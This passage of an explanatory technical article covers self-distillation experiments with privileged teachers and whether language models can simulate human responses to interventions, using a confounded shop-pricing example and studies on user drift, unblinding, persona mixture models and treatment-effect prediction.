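| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking | Thinking | Thinking | 53.5% → 50.7% | 18,013 → 21,250 |
| Thinking | Not thinking | Thinking | 53.5% → 36.6% | 18,013 → 13,291 |
| Not thinking | Thinking | Not thinking | 15.8% → 19.6% | 5,510 → 14,093 |
| Not thinking | Not thinking | Not thinking | 15.8% → 15.2% | 5,510 → 13,634 |
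| Not thinking | Thinking | Thinking | 53.5% → 56.2% | 18,013 → 19,527 |

Accuracy rose only when a thinking teacher supervised a student that wasn't thinking during training. Even then, the solution seems to have contributed little, since removing it from the teacher's input lowered accuracy in the last row only from 56.2% to 55.4%. Answers usually became longer, but in the fourth row their length more than doubled without any gain in accuracy.

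The teacher's mode also affected how much doubt the student expressed. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model with thinking mode off used the word "wait" in 31.6% of its answers. This rose to 47.0% after training with a thinking teacher and fell to 18.2% with a non-thinking one. Seeing the solution therefore doesn't always make a student sound more certain.

There is still good reason to expect students to express less doubt, because a teacher that can see the solution has no need to stop and reconsider. Zhang, Chow and colleagues found that all six versions of the privileged information made the teacher assign lower probability than the student to words such as "wait", "but" and "check" where the student had used them. Some researchers blame this for the loss of accuracy in thinking models, which Robert and Qader put at up to 17% in some work. But the teachers discouraged these words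 whether students improved or got worse, and relaxing the training pressure at these words barely changed how often students used them. Suppressed doubt may contribute to the losses, but these experiments don't show that it is the main cause.

### A perfect teacher with nothing to teach

The string task from *PAST* shows how little a teacher's own success can mean for its student. The student must write T identical binary digits but picks each one at random, so its probability of success is

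2 × 2⁻ᵀ = 2^(1−T).

For ten digits, this is 1/512, or about 0.2%.

The teacher recommends B, the last digit of the student's attempt, at every position. For example, if the student wrote 110, the teacher recommends 0 three times. A teacher that follows this rule when writing its own string produces T copies of B and always succeeds.

The student has to learn from this advice without seeing B. Suppose it has written 11 and is about to choose the third digit. In half of such cases B turns out to be 1 and the teacher recommends 1, and in the other half it recommends 0. If the student gives digit 1 probability p, its average loss is

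−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p),

which is smallest at p = ½. The same holds at every position, because the earlier digits carry no information about B. The student already gives each digit probability ½, so the updates cancel on average and its success rate stays at 2^(1−T).

On-policy data doesn't solve this. The student wrote every partial string the teacher comments on, so the situations in training already match those the student will meet in use. But the teacher's advice also has to depend on something the student can see. More practice strings or a larger network would only estimate the same average of ½ more accurately.

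The task is easy to learn from other feedback. In a three-digit string that starts with 1, the student has a 50% chance of success if it writes another 1, and none if it writes 0. Either a reward for complete strings or a teacher that recommended the previous digit would therefore teach it to repeat the first digit.

*PAST* derives a general condition for when the averaged advice helps. Let q(a) be the teacher's average probability for action a, given what the student can see, and let p(a) be the student's own probability. Let Q(a) be the student's chance of success if it takes a and then continues as before. A small step towards the averaged advice improves the student if

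Σ [q(a) − p(a)] Q(a) > 0, on average over the situations the student meets.

In the string task, q and p are equal, so the sum is zero. A teacher's own success rate doesn't appear in the condition.

The practical method in *PAST* trains the teacher as well as the student. When the student fails, the method rewards the teacher for finding a correct continuation and penalises it for straying far from what the student would write. When the student succeeds, the method trains the teacher to leave the student's behaviour unchanged. On three mathematics benchmarks, this raised the average accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 38.6% to 48.4%, while ordinary self-distillation raised it to 42.8%. Showing the teacher the student's complete attempt without training the teacher gave 43.4%, and training the teacher without showing it the attempt gave 42.9%. With a 4-billion-parameter model,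 the average rose only from 47.7% to 48.5%, and accuracy fell on one of the three benchmarks.

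## Whether pretrained models can predict how people would respond to a change

Developers train an assistant to answer correctly, but researchers who use a language model to simulate people want it to answer as people would. They ask it what people do in a given situation, P(y | x), and what people would do if someone changed one thing and left the rest alone, P(y | do(x)). Pretraining on human text teaches a model to answer the first question, but a hidden confounder can make the answer to the second different.

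### Prices in two kinds of shop

Suppose premium and discount shops are equally common, and a product's price is either high or low. Premium shops charge the high price 80% of the time and discount shops 20% of the time. The table gives the share of customers who buy.

| | Low price | High price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Premium shops | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Discount shops | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| All shops, as recorded | 0.46 | 0.52 |
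| All shops, if a researcher sets the price | 0.55 | 0.40 |

A higher price deters customers in both kinds of shop. But a customer who sees a high price is probably in a premium shop, where people buy more. If the records omit the kind of shop, purchases therefore seem to rise with price, from

0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.46 to 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52.

If a researcher sets the price by tossing a coin, half the customers at each price are in premium shops, and the purchase rate falls from 0.55 at the lower price to 0.40 at the higher one. A model that has perfectly learned the records predicts that this price rise would increase the purchase rate by 6 percentage points, when it would actually reduce it by 15.

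As in self-delusion, the model uses P(θ | x) where it should use P(θ). Here θ is the kind of shop, and the researcher, rather than the model, chose the price x. Ortega and colleagues' rule for conversations wouldn't help, because it only stops the model from treating its own words as evidence, and the price is in the user's message.

Some inferences from the price are legitimate. A real shopper may take a low price as a sign of poor quality, and that is part of the price's effect on the shopper. The simulation goes wrong when the kind of shop, or the shopper's past, changes along with the price.

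### Forty products at eleven prices

Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, looked for this problem in a simulated pricing experiment. They chose a top-selling product from each of 40 categories of groceries and household goods. They gave GPT-4o mini 11 prices for each product, from zero to twice the regular price, and drew 50 answers for each product at each price.

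They first asked the model to fill in facts that the prompt had left open. As the stated price rose, so did the model's figures for the price the customer had paid last time, the price of a competing product, and the number of days until the product expired. These figures may well rise together in real shops, but in an experiment, what a customer paid last time can't depend on a price that a researcher picks today.

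The researchers then compared the model's purchases with a preregistered survey of 1,000 people in the United States, 9 of whom they excluded. Each person said whether they would buy each of the 40 products at a randomly drawn price. People's purchases fell as the price rose, while the model's rose and then fell in an inverted U that remained when the researchers left out the price of zero.

A model could produce the rising part of the curve by inferring from a low price that the food is about to expire, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the curve comes from such inferences. Also, the survey measured what people said they would buy rather than what they bought.

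### More detail in the prompt

The usual remedy for a known confounder is to control for it, which in a simulation means stating more facts in the prompt. Gui and Toubia generated 500 personas for each product, with details such as age, income and household size, and kept each persona the same at every price. This improved the demand curve but did not fully correct it.

For Coca-Cola, they also fixed the price of a competing product at $8.26. The simulated customers then bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than $8.26 and refused it otherwise. Real shoppers often don't know the other price or don't care about it, but mentioning it in the prompt made it decisive. Researchers who analyse human data adjust for a variable after people have decided, so the adjustment can't change what they did, but in a simulation the variable is introduced before the decision and can change it.

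Another test used a panel of real people who had taken the same pricing survey and also answered many psychological questions. Gui and Toubia added these answers to the prompts in stages. The error below is the average gap between simulated and real purchase probabilities.

| Facts about each person | Error |
| --- | --- |
| 14 background facts, such as age and income | 0.225 |
| Plus how readily the person spends money (15) | 0.097 |
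| Plus time preferences and risk aversion (18) | 0.141 |
| Plus loss aversion, financial literacy and numeracy (21) | 0.171 |
| Plus four measures of attitudes and decision-making (25) | 0.203 |
| Plus five personality traits (30) | 0.193 |

Adding one well-chosen fact cut the error by more than half, but adding more facts reversed most of that improvement. The researchers added the facts in only one order, so the test can't show whether the error rose because of the number of facts or because of which facts were added.

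Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, call such shifts in a simulated person's unstated traits "user drift" and propose a way to detect them. They ask the simulated person about something that the treatment could not have changed, such as their race, and compare the answers under the two treatments. Their measure is the total variation distance,

½ Σ |P(z | treatment 1) − P(z | treatment 0)|, summed over the possible answers z.

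In the shop example, with the kind of shop as z, this is ½ (|0.8 − 0.2| + |0.2 − 0.8|) = 0.6, whereas a valid experiment would give 0 apart from sampling noise.

The experiments tested models from several families on an opinion survey in which a leading statement came before the question, and on conversations in which an AI agent praised or criticised a book or film. Drift was substantial in most settings. In the film conversations, the two models the researchers expected to be worst at inferring context, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-4B, hardly drifted. That fits the idea that drift comes from skill at inferring context, but on the opinion survey Gemma-3-4B drifted more than any other model.

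Their remedy is to ask the simulated person for a further trait after each treatment, choose one of the answers at random, and write it into the persona for both treatments. In the shop example, half the chosen answers would come from high-price conversations, where 80% of shops are premium, and half from low-price ones, where 20% are. Half the simulated shops would then be premium, which is correct. But this works only because the two prices are equally common in the records. If premium shops charged the high price 40% of the time and discount shops 5%, the procedure would make 64% of the simulated shops premium instead of the correct 50%.

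In the survey, adding region, income, education and marital status increased the drift in several models. Adding answers to questions about the subject of the treatment then reduced it. In the conversations, the procedure made little difference for GPT-OSS-20B. The test also misses drift in traits that nobody asks about.

### Ambiguous prompts and unblinding

Gui and Toubia trace the problem to ambiguous prompts. A prompt that gives a price of $5 could be about customers in shops that happen to charge $5, or about customers for whom a researcher set the price at $5. They describe a prompting strategy as a function s that turns each question into a prompt. The strategy is ambiguous if s(q₁) = s(q₂) for two questions with different correct answers. Any model, however capable, then gives both questions the same answer and gets at least one of them wrong.

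The theorem doesn't determine which question a model will answer. A model could learn to read every such prompt as describing an experiment, which would suit researchers. It could also answer somewhere in between. Suppose the model in the shop example gives probability r to the price having been set by a coin toss. Its predicted effect of a high price is then

0.06 (1 − r) − 0.15 r = 0.06 − 0.21 r.

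It predicts no effect at r = 2/7, and at r = 1/2 it predicts a fall of 4.5 percentage points instead of 15. A demand curve can therefore slope in the right direction and still be badly confounded.

Gui and Toubia's remedy is unblinding, which means revealing the experimental design in the prompt. Researchers normally hide the design from human participants, who might otherwise change their behaviour to suit it. Gui and Toubia tell the model that the price is drawn at random from a stated range, and that the customer doesn't know this. Unblinding reduced the error by between 1% and over 60% across OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1.

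They also fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on the survey answers for three groups of products and tested it on a fourth. In a second version, they added 10,000 Amazon purchases to the training data, which came from a dataset with no record of customers deciding not to buy.

| Training | Error, design hidden at test | Error, design revealed at test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Survey, design hidden | 0.134 | 0.128 |
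| Survey, design revealed | 0.130 | 0.113 |
| Survey and Amazon, design hidden | 0.233 | 0.126 |
| Survey and Amazon, design revealed | 0.145 | 0.120 |

The Amazon purchase data did the most harm when the prompts did not describe the experiment's design in either training or testing. Describing it gave the model a way to distinguish the experiment from the shopping records.

However, the prompts differed in more than the information about randomisation. The blinded prompt described the model as a customer, while the unblinded one described it as an expert at predicting customers and included the range of prices. Either change could account for some of the gain. The original model with the blinded prompt was also a very poor starting point, because its error was above 0.5, and always answering 0.5 can never produce an error that large.

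Fine-tuning on the survey reduced the error far more than unblinding alone. Because the survey prices were random, a model that learns how people responded to each price learns the causal answer, much as the padlock model did from its own games.

### Persona mixture models

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, start from the idea that a language model infers the author of a text from context. They argue that researchers simulate people with the wrong kind of model. Most tell an instruction-tuned model, which has learned to be an assistant, to play a role. A base model already averages over the people who might be speaking, as in the pooled-model formula, weighting each hidden state z of the speaker by p(z | c), where c is the conversation. Kang and colleagues call a well-calibrated model of this kind a persona mixture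 model. A sample of someone's dialogue or a life story narrows the mixture towards that person. They argue that instruction tuning replaces this flexibility with a single assistant's voice.

The study compared base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, on five collections of dialogue: Reddit threads, two sets of chats between people and AI systems, and two sets of conversations between people with a task to complete. Each model wrote eight versions of a person's next turn.

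One measure, MAUVE, compares two collections of text and gives a score near 1 if they are statistically indistinguishable. Base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on the Reddit threads and AI chats, and instruction-tuned models substantially lower. Base models also assigned about the same probability to human text as to their own, while instruction-tuned models assigned much higher probability to their own.

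In a travel-planning task, each simulated user had a private list of preferences. When the other speaker asked how they were, the human user and the base model just answered politely, while the instruction-tuned model immediately asked for outdoor seating and places that took COVID precautions. Instruction-tuned models expressed 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per turn, compared with 0.9 to 1.2 for base models and 0.9 for people. Part of this gap arose because instruction-tuned models repeated the wording of their list, which made their preferences easier for the automatic annotator to recognise and count.

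Text from base models sometimes drifts off topic or away from the speaker's goal. To correct this, Kang and colleagues propose tandem models, in which a base model writes several candidate turns and an instruction-tuned model picks one without rewriting it. The tandem kept the base models' MAUVE scores and nearly all their variety. It also came closest to matching the order in which people make requests, give information and so on. The table gives the divergence from human sequences of three such acts, where 0 means identical.

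| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned or reasoning version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.330 | 0.346 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.325 | 0.321 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.331 | 0.389 |
| Tandem | 0.280 | |

Good evidence shows that base models talk more like people, though the base version's advantage on this last measure is small for Mistral and absent for Qwen2.5. This evidence doesn't settle whether the models can predict how people would respond to a change, because all these tests compare the model with what people said in recorded conversations, and none changes one thing and checks the response. The conversation c includes any treatment that the researcher describes, so the treatment shifts the weights p(z | c). A perfect persona mixture model of the shop records would predict purchases of 0.46 and 0.52. The selector in a tandem model doesn't remove the error caused by the shift in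 weights if it only picks the candidate that best fits the same context.

A long life story reduces the problem for facts about the person. If the story leaves little doubt about who is speaking, a treatment that comes later can't much change what the model infers about the speaker. But a shopper's life story doesn't show what kind of shop they are in, so the treatment can still change what the model infers about the shop.

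Kang and colleagues also point out that the models are limited by their training text, which records what people say, not what they do. People often fail to carry out their stated intentions, so Kang and colleagues suggest setting the simulation at a later date and asking what the person did, instead of what the person will do. This may narrow the gap between intention and action, but it does not remove the confounding.

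Making personas more consistent doesn't solve this problem either. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, reduced contradictions in simulated users by over 55%. But in the pricing example, a customer who is always in a premium shop at the high price and another who is always in a discount shop at the low price would each be perfectly consistent, even though the type of shop changes with the price.

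Simulated people also fall short on the simpler task of reproducing what people think now. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports that "digital twins", which simulate particular individuals, don't yet reproduce their views. Kang and colleagues attribute many of the failures reported in earlier work to instruction tuning.

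### The model behind the persona

A simulated person's behaviour also depends on which model plays the part. To separate the model's influence from the persona's, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, ran 214 small simulated social networks in which agents wrote posts and commented on one another's. They used several models in each network and rotated the models among the personas from run to run.

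With the other assignments held fixed, a persona received 11.5 comments per post on average when gpt-oss-20b played it and 8.9 when Magistral-Small did. The table shows what share of the variance in comments per post each factor explained.

| Models in the network | Model | Persona |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| 3 | 15.6% | 7.0% |
| 4 | 31.7% | 5.6% |

A simple classifier was 92% accurate at identifying which of the five models had written a text. It was 33% accurate at identifying the persona, well above the 2.3% expected by chance among 43 personas. The personas therefore had some effect on the writing, but the model was much easier to detect.

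It is less certain than the table suggests that the share explained by the model grows with the number of models. All the four-model networks used the same four models, and in two-model networks that share ranged from 2.3% to 25.2% depending on which of the five models the researchers left out of the analysis. The personas came from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and the study made no comparison with human users. Still, the study is a reason to repeat a simulation with several models before attributing its result to the people it is meant to represent.

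### Simulated and real treatment effects

The best evidence that language models can simulate people's responses comes from survey experiments. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 preregistered experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate the participants' answers, then predicted each effect by comparing the average simulated answers between conditions. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, equalling or beating human forecasters. Accuracy remained high for studies that were unpublished when the model's training data ended.

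Other large tests are also encouraging. According to *The AI interviewer*, GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments, but only 47% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. The same paper reports that the method in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) was about 78% accurate on 276 field experiments.

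A model that learned only from confounded records could hardly predict responses to a change well. Confounding may be weaker in survey experiments, because a message a researcher wrote for the experiment reveals less about its reader than a price reveals about a shop. A model can also answer causal questions by drawing on the explanations of cause and effect and the reports of earlier experiments in its training text, as a well-read forecaster would.

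A high correlation shows that a model ranks effects well, but the predicted sizes can still be wrong. If the real effects are 2, 4 and 6 points and the predictions are 6, 12 and 18, the correlation is 1. Gui and Toubia note that GPT-4's predictions in the study by Hewitt and colleagues were systematically too large. A good ranking is enough for choosing which of ten messages to test on people, but not for forecasting how much a price rise will reduce sales.

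*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tests whether simulations that reproduce people's answers also reproduce the effects of treatments. It uses data from an experiment that tried 11 ways of changing climate beliefs and behaviour, with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku each predicted every participant's answers from a personal profile. Li and Ji compared these predictions with those of two standard regressions fitted to the human data.

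| | Language models | Regressions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average error in a person's answer (points out of 100) | 24.3 to 26.1 | 23.0 to 23.7 |
| Average error in a treatment's effect | 8.7 to 9.4 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

The language models predicted individual answers almost as well as the regressions did, but their error on the effects was twice that of the regressions. Across countries, the two kinds of error were almost uncorrelated (0.10). Two further experiments, in 12 and 27 countries, had similar results.

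For example, a simulation that overstates every answer by 5 points, with and without the treatment, gets the effect exactly right because the errors cancel. A simulation that is 4 points too low without the treatment and 4 points too high with it is more accurate for both groups, but overstates the effect by 8 points. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) states more generally that even small prediction errors can cause a large bias if they correlate with the variable under study, which here is the treatment.

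Choosing the prompt that best fits individual answers can even increase the error in the predicted effects. Li and Ji selected prompts using only the untreated participants, as a researcher without experimental results would have to. Showing the models examples from similar respondents gave the best fit but increased the effect error in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude's predictions of climate-friendly actions, it rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A prompt that made the models reason from values to beliefs to actions reduced the effect error in eight of the nine, but a researcher judging by fit to individual answers would not have consistently chosen it.

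Actions were the hardest outcome to predict. The correlation between belief in climate change and action was only 0.11 among the human participants, but 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulated answers. The models seem to predict what people do partly from what they believe. But telling the models to drop this assumption increased the error for actions in all three treatments that Li and Ji tried, so the assumption can't fully explain why actions were hard to predict.

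All three models in that study were small and are now old. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, ran a preregistered test on the much newer Claude Sonnet 5.5. On three measures of intentions, the treatment's effects on the model matched its effects on people within a set margin. But the human effects were so close to zero that a simulator whose answers never changed would also have passed. On beliefs about social norms, the treatment moved people by 0.351 standard deviations and the model by 0.065. After seeing the results, the researchers added the comparison with this simulator and chose to emphasise norm beliefs, so these findings need a fresh test.

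### Human data as a supplement or a replacement

One way to use human data is to fine-tune a model on many past experiments. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues assembled 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. Their best model's predictions for new studies were 36% better aligned with human answers. Where researchers assigned the treatments at random, such data doesn't contain the false association between treatment and person. But the 36% measures the fit to people's answers, which Li and Ji found to be a poor guide to the accuracy of predicted effects.

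van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, recommend using simulations to supplement human participants, not to replace them. In one method of this kind, researchers run a small human experiment and simulate both its participants and a much larger group. They then calculate

effect = simulated effect in the large group + (human effect − simulated effect) among the participants.

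In the shop example, a perfect model of the records predicts a rise of 6 points in both groups, and the human experiment finds a fall of 15, apart from sampling error. The estimate is 6 + (−15 − 6) = −15, so the model's bias cancels. The simulation helps only if its predictions track the differences between people closely enough to reduce the sampling error, and van Loon and Kanopka work out when methods like this do so. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) likewise starts from a human experiment that supplies both a real and a simulated outcome for each participant. Assigning prompts at random shows how a treatment changes a model's answers, but connecting those answers to what people do requires human outcomes.
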